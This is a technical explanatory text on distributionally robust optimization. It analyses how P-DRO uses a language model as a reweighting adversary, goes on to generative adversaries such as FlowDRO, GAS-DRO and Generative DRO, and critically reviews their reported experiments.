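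## Building an adversary from a generative model's probabilities

P-DRO, the method in the 2021 paper by Michel and colleagues, came before RP-DRO and obtains its weights less directly. Its adversary is a generative model $q_\psi$, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label. The two players solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\,\|\,p)\le\kappa,$$

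so the uncertainty set holds every distribution that the model can represent within a KL divergence of $\kappa$ from the data. Gradient descent on this objective doesn't work for a neural text model. Michel and colleagues replaced it with something trainable through a series of approximations. Each gives something up, and reversing the KL divergence gives up part of what a limited adversary is for.

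### A language model as the adversary

The adversary is a small version of GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. To include the label, Michel and colleagues put a special token for it in front of the sentence. The probability of a pair is then a product of predictions:

$$q_\psi(x,y)=q_\psi(y)\prod_t q_\psi(x_t\mid y,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

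This form makes the planted pattern in BiasedSST easy to express, because the adversary can reweight a whole subgroup by changing its prediction at one point in the sentence. Only 5% of the positive reviews begin with "so ,", so a model that fits the data gives that opening a probability of about 0.05 after the positive label. If the adversary raises this probability to 0.5 and changes nothing else, every positive review with the prefix becomes 10 times as probable, and every other positive review becomes about half as probable.

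Before adversarial training starts, the language model has to fit the ordinary data. Michel and colleagues first trained it for ten epochs on WikiText-103, a general collection of text, which helped because the task datasets were small. They then trained it on the labelled examples of the task. The resulting parameters, $\psi_0$, maximize the probability of the training pairs, and $q_{\psi_0}$ estimates the training distribution $p$.

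### Weighting real examples

The obvious way to train the learner would be to sample labelled sentences from the adversary. The learner would then have no other source of examples, and it would learn from every implausible sentence and every wrong label the adversary produced. Michel and colleagues kept the real examples and weighted them by the likelihood ratio $q_\psi/p$ instead. Since $p$ is unknown, they divided by $q_{\psi_0}$, and the learner minimizes

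$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat p}\left[\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}\ \ell(x,y;\theta)\right].$$

The adversary starts at $\psi=\psi_0$, so every weight begins at 1 and the learner's first step is an ERM step. Any language model gives long sentences and rare words tiny probabilities, but this effect appears in both the numerator and denominator of the weight and cancels. The weight therefore reflects only how the adversary's probabilities have changed since adversarial training began, which may be why a much weaker language model also worked as the adversary.

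With this substitution, the weights average 1 only if $q_{\psi_0}$ matches $p$ exactly. The adversary can also move probability to sentences outside the training set, which lowers the weights of training examples without raising any others to compensate. P-DRO doesn't renormalize the learner's weights to correct for this.

Sentence length also adds noise, because a sentence's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small changes multiply. If the adversary makes each token of a 20-token sentence 10% more probable, the sentence's weight becomes $1.1^{20}\approx6.7$, even if those changes are unrelated to the learner's errors.

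The weighting also means that the learner trains only on real sentences, although the adversary could produce new ones. Wen and Yang (2026) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* that P-DRO wastes the ability of generative models to go beyond the support of the data, because the KL limit keeps its adversary there. They are right that this ability is wasted, but in practice the cause is the weighting. After the approximations below, the adversary can put probability on new sentences, but the learner never trains on them.

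### From a hard limit to a fixed temperature

The adversary should raise the same weighted loss while staying within the KL limit. Enforcing the limit would mean finding, after every step, the closest parameters that satisfy it, which is itself a difficult optimization problem for a neural language model. Michel and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty on the adversary's KL divergence, weighted by a fixed coefficient $\tau$.

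They also treated the ratio $p/q_{\psi_0}$ as a constant. Setting it to 1, the adversary's objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\,\ell-\tau\big(\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)-\kappa\big)
=-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\log\frac{q_\psi}{p\,e^{\ell/\tau}}+\tau\kappa .$$

The denominator $p\,e^{\ell/\tau}$ isn't a distribution until we divide it by its total. Define

$$q^*(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)\,e^{\ell(x,y;\theta)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\ell/\tau}.$$

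The objective is then

$$-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)+\tau\log Z+\tau\kappa ,$$

and only the first term depends on $\psi$. The adversary's task is therefore to match $q^*$ as closely as it can, and $q^*$ is the worst case that Hu and Hong derived for the KL ball.

When the temperature $\tau$ is fixed, the adversary's divergence changes with the losses, whereas in a ball of fixed radius the temperature does. The divergence can far exceed any intended limit while some losses are much larger than others, and it falls back toward zero if the learner comes to fit every example equally well. Since nothing enforces a limit during training, the stopping rule has to reject adversaries whose divergence is too large.

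Treating $p/q_{\psi_0}$ as constant can change the adversary's weights substantially, because in the exact derivation this ratio multiplies the loss inside the exponent. If the ratio equaled $c$ for every example, dropping it would only change the temperature from $\tau/c$ to $\tau$. But the ratio varies, because the language model fits some sentences better than others. At $\tau=0.01$ and a loss of 0.5, a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1 would change the exponent from 50 to 55 and multiply the weight by about 148. With this simplification, the adversary and the learner no longer work on exactly the same quantity, but errors in the density estimate stay out of the exponent, where they would do the most damage.

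### Reversing the KL divergence

Matching $q^*$ by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)$ means averaging over sentences sampled from the adversary, which gives very noisy gradients. It also requires the value of $p$ at each sampled sentence, which is unknown. Replacing $p$ with the empirical distribution of the training set makes the divergence infinite for every $\psi$, because a language model gives some probability to sentences outside the training set.

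Michel and colleagues minimized $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$ instead. Its average runs over $q^*$, which is the training data with new weights, so it needs no samples from the adversary. Leaving out the part that doesn't depend on $\psi$, the adversary minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\psi)=-\frac1Z\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big[e^{\ell(x,y;\theta)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\Big].$$

The adversary is trained like an ordinary language model, with a weight of $e^{\ell/\tau}/Z$ on each example. P-DRO therefore computes roughly the weights that a KL ball would use, fits a language model to them by weighted maximum likelihood, and gives the learner the weights implied by the fitted model. The two sets of weights differ because the model can't reproduce the first set exactly.

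Michel and colleagues call the reversal "a rather crude approximation" and refer to *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi et al., 2016) for its implications. Norouzi and colleagues trained models to produce transcripts and translations, with a reward for closeness to the correct output. The reward corresponds to the learner's loss in P-DRO, and the model to the adversary. Norouzi and colleagues showed that both directions have the same optimum when the model can match the target distribution, and that the reversed gradient is easier to estimate because its samples come from a fixed target rather than a model that changes during training. On TIMIT, a speech recognition benchmark, their method lowered the error rate from 22.2% to 19.9%.

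These arguments apply only partly to P-DRO, because its target changes with every update of the learner. More importantly, the two directions have the same optimum only if the model can match the target, and a limited adversary is useful because it can't match the target.

We can see the difference on the eight examples used earlier, where the limited adversary weights two cells, the minority pair and everything else. The original direction gives the cell weights already worked out there. In the reversed direction, maximum likelihood gives each cell the total weight its members have under $q^*$, which is proportional to

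$$(\text{number of examples in the cell})\times(\text{mean of } e^{\text{loss}/\tau}\text{ in the cell}).$$

The original direction averages the losses and then takes the exponential, and the reversed one takes the exponentials first. One extreme loss hardly affects an average of losses but can dominate an average of exponentials. At $\tau=1$ the shares of the total weight are:

| | Five easy examples | Two minority examples | One mislabelled example |
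|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (ERM) | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| KL ball | 17.8% | 17.5% | 64.7% |
| Two cells, original direction | 55.3% | 33.6% | 11.1% |
| Two cells, reversed direction | 68.7% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The reversed adversary gives the minority the same share it has in the KL ball, which is less than under ERM. It spreads the mislabelled example's weight over the whole large cell, so the learner concentrates on the examples it already handles well instead of on one wrong label. Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At $\tau=0.25$ the minority's share is 64% in the original direction and less than 0.1% in the reversed one.

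The two directions agree if all examples in a cell have the same loss, so the reversal does little harm when the learner fails uniformly on a subgroup and the rest of the data is clean, which describes BiasedSST fairly well. It does the most harm with noisy labels, which limited adversaries are supposed to withstand. Michel and colleagues added label noise to BiasedSST, but their experiment doesn't establish how much this matters, because it used the learned adversary from RP-DRO, which trains in the original direction. P-DRO also never reaches the optimum of its reversed objective, because the adversary takes a single small step for each step of the learner.

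### What a temperature of 0.01 means

Michel and colleagues used $\tau=0.01$ as their starting configuration and in their toxicity experiments. At that temperature, a loss that is higher by 0.1 multiplies an example's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and one that is higher by 0.05 multiplies it by about 148. The target $q^*$ therefore puts nearly all its weight on the few examples with the highest loss, and often on just one.

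Norouzi and colleagues obtained their results in much milder settings. Their best temperature for speech recognition was 0.9, and their reward fell by 1 for each edit needed to correct the output, so one more edit divided an output's weight by about 3. Their bound on the gap between the two divergences also grows as $1/\tau^2$ for a given mismatch between the model's scores and the rewards. At $\tau=0.01$, a mismatch of 0.1 on one output allows a gap of 100, so the bound provides no reassurance.

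Such extreme targets can still produce a useful adversary because the language model shares its parameters among all sentences. Raising the probability of one misclassified positive review that has the prefix also makes the prefix more probable after the positive label, which increases the weight of every similar review. The quirks of individual hard sentences seldom recur, so they have less effect over many steps. If this explanation is right, the adversary avoids the KL ball's weakness because it generalizes across sentences and takes small steps, while the KL penalty contributes little. The features the model learns from hard sentences are not guaranteed to be those of a neglected subgroup.

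The results on BiasedSST are encouraging but noisy. P-DRO reached 35.0% worst-group accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over five runs, compared with 28.1% for Michel and colleagues' nonparametric baseline. The baseline applied weights of the same exponential form directly to the learner, searching in each batch for the temperature that gave a chosen divergence.

### The running normalizer

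The weights $e^{\ell/\tau}/Z$ require $Z$, the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ over the whole training set. As with RP-DRO's ratios, averaging over the full dataset at every step takes too much computation, and the current batch alone gives a biased estimate of $1/Z$. Michel and colleagues chose something in between, an average over the current batch and the $k$ batches before it:

$$\tilde Z_k=\frac{S_{t-k}+\dots+S_t}{n_{t-k}+\dots+n_t}.$$

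$n_i$ is the number of examples in the batch at step $i$, and $S_i$ is the sum of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ over that batch, computed from the learner's losses at that step. The losses from earlier batches are already available, so the average takes almost no extra computation.

The window lets a batch's influence on the adversary depend on how difficult the batch is. Suppose the hardest example in the current batch has a loss of 0.4 and one from three batches ago had a loss of 0.5. With $\tau=0.01$, the older example dominates $\tilde Z_k$, and every weight in the current batch is tiny. Michel and colleagues trained the adversary with plain gradient descent, whose steps are proportional to the gradient, so the current batch hardly changes the adversary. If each batch had its own normalizer, the weights in every batch would average 1, and the hardest example in an easy batch would influence the adversary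 as strongly as the hardest example in a difficult one.

A short window can miss rare examples with very large weights and so underestimate $Z$, which makes the adversary's steps too large. A long window includes losses from earlier versions of the learner. Even if the learner has since fixed the example with the loss of 0.5, that example still suppresses the adversary's updates until it leaves the window. Standard 32-bit arithmetic overflows at about $e^{89}$, which corresponds to a loss of 0.89 at this temperature, so an implementation has to compute these quantities using logarithms.

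### Testing the approximations on a toy problem

Michel and colleagues tested whether the changes to the adversary's objective were necessary on a problem small enough to train without them. The data were 10,000 points in the plane from two normally distributed domains, one 50 times larger than the other. The line that best separated the two classes differed between the domains. The model was a logistic regression, which can learn only one line and so must trade accuracy in one domain against accuracy in the other.

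The adversary was a round Gaussian with a fixed width $\sigma$, and its only parameters were the two coordinates of its center. With equal widths, the weight $q_\psi/q_{\psi_0}$ has a simple form:

$$\log\frac{q_\psi(x)}{q_{\psi_0}(x)}=\frac{(\psi-\psi_0)\cdot x}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The log weight is linear in the position of the point, so the adversary can only choose a direction in the plane and increase the weights steadily along it. The KL limit is easy to enforce because the divergence from the starting Gaussian is $\|\psi-\psi_0\|^2/2\sigma^2$, which makes the limit a circle around the starting center. If a step takes the center outside the circle, the adversary can move it back to the edge.

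Michel and colleagues compared ERM with three versions of P-DRO over ten runs (means and standard deviations, in percent):

| | Average accuracy | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 49.8 ± 0.1 |
| Unconstrained game | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 49.9 ± 0.1 |
| Game with explicit KL limit | 76.6 ± 9.9 | 58.4 ± 9.3 |
| Fixed $\tau$ and reversed KL | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 64.3 ± 1.3 |

ERM and the unconstrained game had almost the same worst-domain accuracy, but for different reasons. ERM did well overall but no better than chance in the small domain, whereas the unconstrained game diverged and left the learner at chance in every domain. The explicit KL limit prevented total failure, but results varied greatly from run to run. The relaxed version reached a higher worst-domain accuracy and varied about a seventh as much between runs.

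The reversed objective may be more stable because it gives the adversary a definite target. For this Gaussian, weighted maximum likelihood pulls the center toward the weighted average of the training points, which always lies among them.

The gain in stability is clearer than the gain in accuracy. With ten runs, the standard error of the 58.4% figure is about 3 points, so the 6-point difference in means is only suggestive. Michel and colleagues reported the best of four settings for both the explicit limit and the relaxation, which makes both look better. They also introduced the fixed temperature and the reversal together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With only two parameters, the adversary is too simple to show the problems that appear in a language model, where the ratio for a sentence is a product over many tokens.

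### What the generative model costs

P-DRO works only with generative models that give exact probabilities, because its weights are ratios of those probabilities. This excludes several common kinds, such as variational autoencoders, which generate data from hidden variables. Their exact probabilities are intractable, so researchers train them on a bound instead.

Exact probabilities can take a lot of computation even where they are available. A language model has to produce a distribution over the whole vocabulary at every position, while a classifier of similar size produces one output for the sentence. The problem is worse for images, because an autoregressive image model assigns a probability to each value given the earlier ones, and each image in the 2022 experiments had 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels with three color channels). Michel and colleagues tried such models and found them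 "prohibitively slow", so they reported P-DRO results only on text.

P-DRO also adds the adversary's learning rate, the temperature and the length of the normalizer's window to the learner's settings. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (Michel, 2021) gives these settings, the approximations and the reliance on a generative model as reasons for moving to RP-DRO. The learner uses only the ratio $q_\psi/q_{\psi_0}$, so a network can output that ratio directly, without a fitted density or token-by-token probabilities. Because RP-DRO evaluates its objective on real examples, it can also keep the KL divergence in its original direction.

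## Building an adversary that generates new data

A reweighting adversary changes how much each training example counts, so the learner's update is always a weighted sum of gradients from the same $n$ examples:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad w_i\ge 0.$$

An adversary that only reweights the training data cannot add new examples. If a shop's records contain daily demands of up to 40 units, the adversary can give the 40-unit days any weight, but the learner will never train on a 45-unit day. P-DRO has the same limit because it uses its language model only to weight real sentences, although the model could generate new ones.

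The adversary can also be a network that turns random noise, or an existing example, into a new example for the learner to train on. The usual KL limit doesn't work for this kind of adversary, because that limit allows only reweightings of the training set. Each method therefore needs another way to keep the adversary near the data, and this choice largely determines which new examples the learner sees.

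### Moving the data with a flow

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Its squared form is

$$W_2^2(q,p)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',x)\sim\pi}\,\|x'-x\|^2,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all the ways of pairing the mass of $q$ with the mass of $p$. Take a training set with demands of 10, 20 and 30 and a shifted set with 12, 22 and 32. The cheapest pairing moves each point by 2, so the distance is 2, while the KL divergence between the two sets is infinite.

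Chen Xu, Jonghyeok Lee and colleagues built an adversary on this distance in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023). Their method, FlowDRO, looks for the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball around the data. The adversary is a *normalizing flow*, a network $T_\psi$ that moves every point through an invertible transformation. Lagrangian duality replaces the limit on the distance with a price $\lambda$, which gives

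$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_q\,\ell-\lambda\,W_2^2(q,p).$$

This has the form of a *Wasserstein proximal step*, which improves an objective while paying for the distance from a starting distribution. Researchers had already trained flow networks to take such steps, and Xu and colleagues adapted that technique. In terms of the network, the problem is

$$\max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ell(T_\psi(x))-\lambda\,\|T_\psi(x)-x\|^2\big].$$

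The adversary moves each point to increase the loss, stopping when a further move would add more to the penalty than to the loss. If the loss rises with a slope of 2 and $\lambda=4$, a move of length $d$ has a net gain of $2d-4d^2$, which is largest at $d=0.25$. The penalty uses the mean squared distance between each old point and the new point the flow moves it to. $W_2^2$ is the minimum of this mean over all pairings of old and new points, so the penalty never understates the distance.

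If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no distribution in the ball of radius $\delta$ around the data can raise the expected loss by more than $L\delta$. The usual DRO upper bound is harder to get because it requires the true worst case. Any learned adversary trained by gradient steps may not reach that worst case, and the loss it finds is then too low to serve as a bound.

Xu and colleagues applied FlowDRO to adversarial learning, robust hypothesis testing and differential privacy, and they report gains in efficiency and performance on numerical examples. Their adversary can produce new data, but the ball does not distinguish realistic data from unrealistic data. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) object in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the ball determines which shifts FlowDRO allows, and the network only represents them. Adding scattered specks to an image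 of a digit can move it as far as thickening the pen stroke, although only the thicker stroke is something a writer might produce.

### Searching over a generator's parameters

Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, define the uncertainty set through the generator itself. They use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise. In training, the procedure adds random noise to real examples in many small steps, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an example, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The network's average squared error on the real data, with a weight for each step, is the training loss $J(\psi)$. The two players solve

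$$\min_\theta\ \max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\psi}\,\ell(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\psi)\le b.$$

The adversary may change the generator's parameters in any way that keeps the original training loss on the real data within a budget $b$. GAS-DRO (DRO with a generative ambiguity set), a 2026 method, extends this to other generators trained on a likelihood bound, including variational autoencoders.

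The limit on $J$ works because it also limits a KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\psi)\le J(\psi)+\text{a constant}.$$

The training distribution is the first argument of this divergence, whereas it is the second in the KL ball. The divergence stays finite when $q_\psi$ produces new data, and becomes infinite only if $q_\psi$ stops covering some of the real data. The constant doesn't depend on $\psi$, but it includes the unknown entropy of the data. The budget $b$ is therefore not a KL radius, and it can be interpreted only relative to the fitted generator's loss.

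This direction of the divergence penalizes bad data only weakly. Suppose 90% of the adversary's output follows the training distribution and the other 10% is arbitrary. The divergence is then at most $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$, however absurd the new examples are. The constraint mostly penalizes the generator for failing to cover real data. Realism has to come from the network, which may be unable to produce absurd examples without also getting worse on real ones.

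The inner update can't differentiate the expected loss directly, because $\psi$ determines which examples appear. Wen and Yang therefore borrow from reinforcement learning, treating each denoising step as an action and the learner's loss on the finished example as the reward. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) computes the ratio of a sampled denoising path's probability under the current generator to its probability under a reference generator. It raises the probability of paths that lead to high losses, but increasing the ratio past a limit (1.4 in their forecasting experiments) no longer improves the objective. To save computation, Wen and Yang adjust only the last 15 of 500 denoising steps. A multiplier $\mu$ sets the weight of the constraint, rising when $J$ exceeds $b$ and falling otherwise. The learner then trains on a batch of newly generated examples.

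By the main theorem, after $K$ updates of the multiplier, the average loss the adversary achieves falls short of the highest loss in the set by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt K$. The proof assumes the adversary solves its penalized problem exactly at every update, which PPO on a neural network doesn't do. A corollary covers generators that can't represent every relevant shift. If every possible test distribution lies within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of something the generator can produce within its budget, the shortfall grows by at most $L_x\Gamma$, where $L_x$ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance in the data.

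### Forecasting electricity emissions

In the main experiment, Wen and Yang trained models to predict the next hourly value of the carbon intensity of electricity. They used 438 training sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and 14 test sets from earlier Californian years, Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. All the methods trained the same small recurrent forecaster. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the test sets, the error on the worst set, and the computing resources used for training.

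| Method | Average error | Worst error | Training time (s) | GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 | 33 |
| ERM with added diffusion-generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 | 417 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 | 417 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 | 417 |
| DRAGEN (Wasserstein ball in a generator's latent space) | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 | 434 |
| P-DRO with a diffusion model | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 | 11,576 |
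| GAS-DRO with a diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 | 12,239 |
| GAS-DRO with a variational autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 | 5,849 |

The second row is the most informative because it uses generated data without an adversary. Adding this data to ordinary training lowers ERM's error by 0.0179, and the worst-case search lowers it by another 0.0108. About 62% of the improvement therefore comes from generated data alone, which also did slightly better on average than the KL ball. The Wasserstein ball did worse than both, so being able to create new data is not enough by itself.

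GAS-DRO with a diffusion model had a lower error than the other methods on all 14 test sets, but several things weaken the comparison. Wen and Yang don't report how much the results varied between runs. They say they tuned every method on validation datasets, but their description of the data lists only training and test sets, so it's unclear whether the test years influenced the settings. Their version of P-DRO uses a diffusion model, and they attribute its heavy computation to sampling from that model. The original P-DRO uses a model with exact probabilities and never samples from it. The 2025 paper reports the same errors under the method's earlier name, D-DRO, so both papers report the same experiment.

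Wen and Yang also trained a very small digit classifier on 4,096 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They tested it on MNIST, on digits from American mail, and on corrupted copies of both. GAS-DRO, which used a variational autoencoder in this experiment, averaged 71.5% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for DRAGEN and 62.0% for ERM. On clean MNIST images, it scored 85.3%, slightly below ERM's 85.6%.

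### Generative DRO and the Sinkhorn divergence

Zhang and colleagues call their method Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization and shorten it to GDRO, which is easy to confuse with group DRO. We'll call it Generative DRO. It differs from the other methods in what it makes robust. Someone has already trained a generator that predicts uncertain outcomes, such as tomorrow's demand, from a context $x$, such as recent sales. A decision $w$, such as how much stock to order, takes the place of the learner. The adversary is a second generator $q_\psi$, and the problem for one context is

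$$\min_w\ \max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\psi(\cdot|x)}\,f(w,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_\varepsilon\big(q_\psi(\cdot|x),\,p_0(\cdot|x)\big)\le\rho.$$

Here $p_0$ is the original (*nominal*) generator, $f$ is the cost of the decision, and $S_\varepsilon$ is the *Sinkhorn divergence*, a smoothed version of the squared Wasserstein distance. To define it, first add a penalty to the transport problem:

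$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(q,p)=\min_\pi\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\,\|y'-y\|^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q\otimes p)\Big\}.$$

The penalty favours pairings that spread mass out, with $q\otimes p$ as the extreme case in which the two points are independent. It makes the problem quicker to solve and the result differentiable in the position of every generated point. It also makes the distance from a distribution to itself positive, so the Sinkhorn divergence subtracts that bias:

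$$S_\varepsilon(q,p)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(q,p)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(q,q)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(p,p).$$

It can be computed from samples alone, even for generators that have no usable probabilities, such as generative adversarial networks, or that a company offers only as a service.

Zhang and colleagues bound the error from the smoothing. For two sets of $M$ equally weighted points,

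$$\big|S_\varepsilon-W_2^2\big|\le\varepsilon\log M.$$

An optimal unsmoothed plan pairs the points one to one, so it has $M$ entries of $1/M$, where independent pairing would put $1/M^2$. Its KL penalty is therefore $\log M$, and $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ exceeds $W_2^2$ by between 0 and $\varepsilon\log M$. Both self-distances are zero without smoothing, so they lie in the same range. $S_\varepsilon-W_2^2$ is one number from this range minus half of each of two others, so its absolute value is at most $\varepsilon\log M$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $M=256$, the bound is $0.05\times5.55\approx0.28$. When the points lie far apart relative to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, smoothing raises all three terms by nearly the same amount, and most of the increase cancels.

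The experiments used fewer samples for the robust methods, 128 for inventory and 8 for navigation, which lowers the bound to 0.24 for inventory and 0.10 for navigation. The radius $\rho$ was 2.5 on the synthetic inventory task, so the smoothing could shift it by at most a tenth of its value.

### The primal-dual loop

The algorithm alternates between adversary, multiplier and decision. It first draws $M$ outcomes from the nominal generator and $M$ noise inputs for the adversary, and keeps both fixed. Write $F$ for the average cost over the adversary's outcomes and $s$ for the Sinkhorn divergence between the two sets. Each round then has three kinds of update:

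1. The adversary takes several gradient steps that raise $F-\mu(s-\rho)$.
2. The multiplier becomes $\mu\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \mu+\eta_\mu(s-\rho)\}$, where $\eta_\mu$ is its step size. The algorithm also records the gradient of the cost with respect to the decision.
3. After several cycles of the first two, the decision moves against the average of the recorded gradients, and the multiplier returns to its starting value.

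In the navigation experiment, the multiplier $\mu$ started at 5 with a step size of 10. If the radius is 0.5 and the adversary's divergence reaches 0.7, the multiplier rises to $5+10\times0.2=7$, which penalizes divergence more heavily. If the divergence then falls to 0.3, the multiplier returns to 5. The multiplier plays the same role as the temperature in P-DRO and RP-DRO, but it adjusts during training to keep the divergence near a chosen radius.

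The adversary's gradient passes through its generated outcomes, so its generator and the cost must both be differentiable. GAS-DRO needs only the value of the loss, because PPO treats it as a reward. The nominal generator in Generative DRO can be a black box that returns samples. Zhang and colleagues didn't fully test this advantage, because the adversary in their experiments started from the nominal generator's architecture. If the nominal generator were closed, someone would first have to fit a second generator that comes within the radius.

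The radius limits how much damage the adversary can do. If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average cost over the adversary's samples differs from that over the nominal samples by at most

$$L\sqrt{\rho+\varepsilon\log M}.$$

On the synthetic inventory task, a shortage costs 15 to 25 per unit on each of 20 products, so $L$ is about 90. If Zhang and colleagues measured distance in units of demand, the limit is about $90\times1.66\approx150$. For comparison, decisions based on the nominal generator cost about 437 on average in frequent contexts and 537 in rare ones. Their convergence theorem for the whole loop, which requires a convex cost and exact maximization by the adversary, leaves a gap of twice the limit, about 300, however long the algorithm runs. They note that the gap may come from their proof. These figures are so large relative to the costs that the theory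 is little help in predicting how well the method will do, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

### The inventory and navigation results

The inventory task is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before knowing demand. Ordering too much costs 1 to 3 per unit, and ordering too little costs much more. In the synthetic version, one context in ten is rare, and in a rare context demand has a 10% chance of following a shifted pattern. A variational autoencoder trained on these data tends to underestimate that pattern. *Regret* is the extra cost compared with an oracle that has access to the true demand distribution.

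| Method | Regret, frequent contexts | Regret, rare contexts | Average cost on real sales data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal generator | 13.55 | 22.63 | 1,230 |
| KL reweighting of its samples | 28.44 | 26.63 | 1,459 |
| Wasserstein ball | 13.74 | 18.41 | 1,213 |
| GAS-DRO | 8.22 | 15.89 | 1,712 |
| Generative DRO | 6.63 | 9.01 | 1,203 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 60% reduction in regret, from 22.63 to 9.01, in rare contexts. The total cost in those contexts fell by only 2.5%, from 537.09 to 523.47, because even the oracle's cost is 514.46. If the 200 test contexts follow the training distribution, about 20 were rare. The paper reports no variation between runs.

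KL reweighting had higher regret than the nominal generator in both kinds of context. In rare contexts it ordered 28.25 units on average, almost the same as the oracle's 28.35, but it had the highest cost of all the methods. It evidently ordered about the right amount in total but allocated it badly. Reweighting can only make whole samples more common, while the generator can change the pattern of demand across products.

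The last column shows results on M5, a public collection of real retail sales, where the gain is much smaller. Generative DRO cost 2.2% less than the nominal generator and 0.8% less than the Wasserstein ball. GAS-DRO cost the most, 39% more than the nominal generator, because it ordered far too much. Its budget may have caused this. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 0.8 times the fitted generator's training loss, and at 0.2 times on the synthetic task. Read literally, these budgets would exclude the fitted generator itself, so the figures are probably an allowance above that loss, but the paper doesn't make this clear. Each group's method did best in that group's own experiments.

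For navigation, Zhang and colleagues used SocialGAN, an existing generative adversarial network that predicts the next 12 frames of pedestrians' movements from the previous 8. GAS-DRO could not be used with SocialGAN because it requires a generator whose training loss has a particular form. In each of 200 tasks, four in each of 50 scenes, a simulated robot uses the predicted movements to plan a 12-step path to a goal. The path is then checked against the pedestrians' recorded movements, and coming within 0.5 meters of a pedestrian counts as a collision.

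| Method | Collisions | Near misses (within 0.8 m) | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal generator | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL reweighting | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Wasserstein ball | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generative DRO | 11 | 55 | 195 |

Collisions fell by half, from 22 to 11, but the robot didn't reach its goal in five tasks. The margin over KL reweighting is only three collisions, and tasks in the same scene aren't independent. The difference in near misses is clearer, at 55 against 90.

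The Wasserstein baseline moved the predicted pedestrian paths directly, so the robot had to plan around movements that a pedestrian might never make. The robot collided more often than it did with no robustness method. This failure may not carry over to FlowDRO, because its flow applies one smooth transformation to all points, while the baseline moved each point freely. The Wasserstein method also had 180 optimization rounds, while Generative DRO had up to 500 for risky tasks.

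All of these results concern one decision in one context, made after the generator's training has finished. Generative DRO must run the whole loop again for each new context, because it doesn't produce a hardened predictor that works on the next input. For a risky navigation task, this means $500\times5\times8=20{,}000$ adversary updates to plan 12 steps. There is enough time for this when placing a daily stock order, but a robot among moving people may not have enough.

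Working in one context does avoid a problem that Zhang and colleagues raise with GAS-DRO, which limits the generator's loss averaged over the training data. They object that this doesn't necessarily limit the error in the context that matters. If a context makes up 1% of the data, its loss can grow tenfold while the average rises by only 9%.

### Wrong labels and unrealistic data

A reweighting adversary can exaggerate existing labelling errors, but a generator can create new ones. If the learner gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every example, as in the earlier label-noise example, flipping a label raises the loss about 22-fold. An adversary that generates labels along with inputs can therefore gain more by flipping labels than by finding difficult inputs. Flipping 10% of the labels triples the average loss and, by the calculation above, adds at most 0.105 to the divergence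 that GAS-DRO limits.

The alternative is to give each generated input the label of the real example it came from. In their digit experiment, Wen and Yang encode a training image, shift its code slightly and decode the result, so the new image can take the original's label. This is safe while the shift is too small to change which digit the image shows. But the adversary chooses shifts that raise the loss, and one way to raise it is to turn a 1 into a 7 that is still labeled 1. A larger budget makes this more likely.

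The inventory and navigation decisions avoid the problem. They need no labels, because the generated demand or movement is itself the uncertain quantity. Forecasting avoids it only partly, because a generated sequence supplies its own target, but if the generator distorts how each hour depends on the last, the forecaster learns the distortion.

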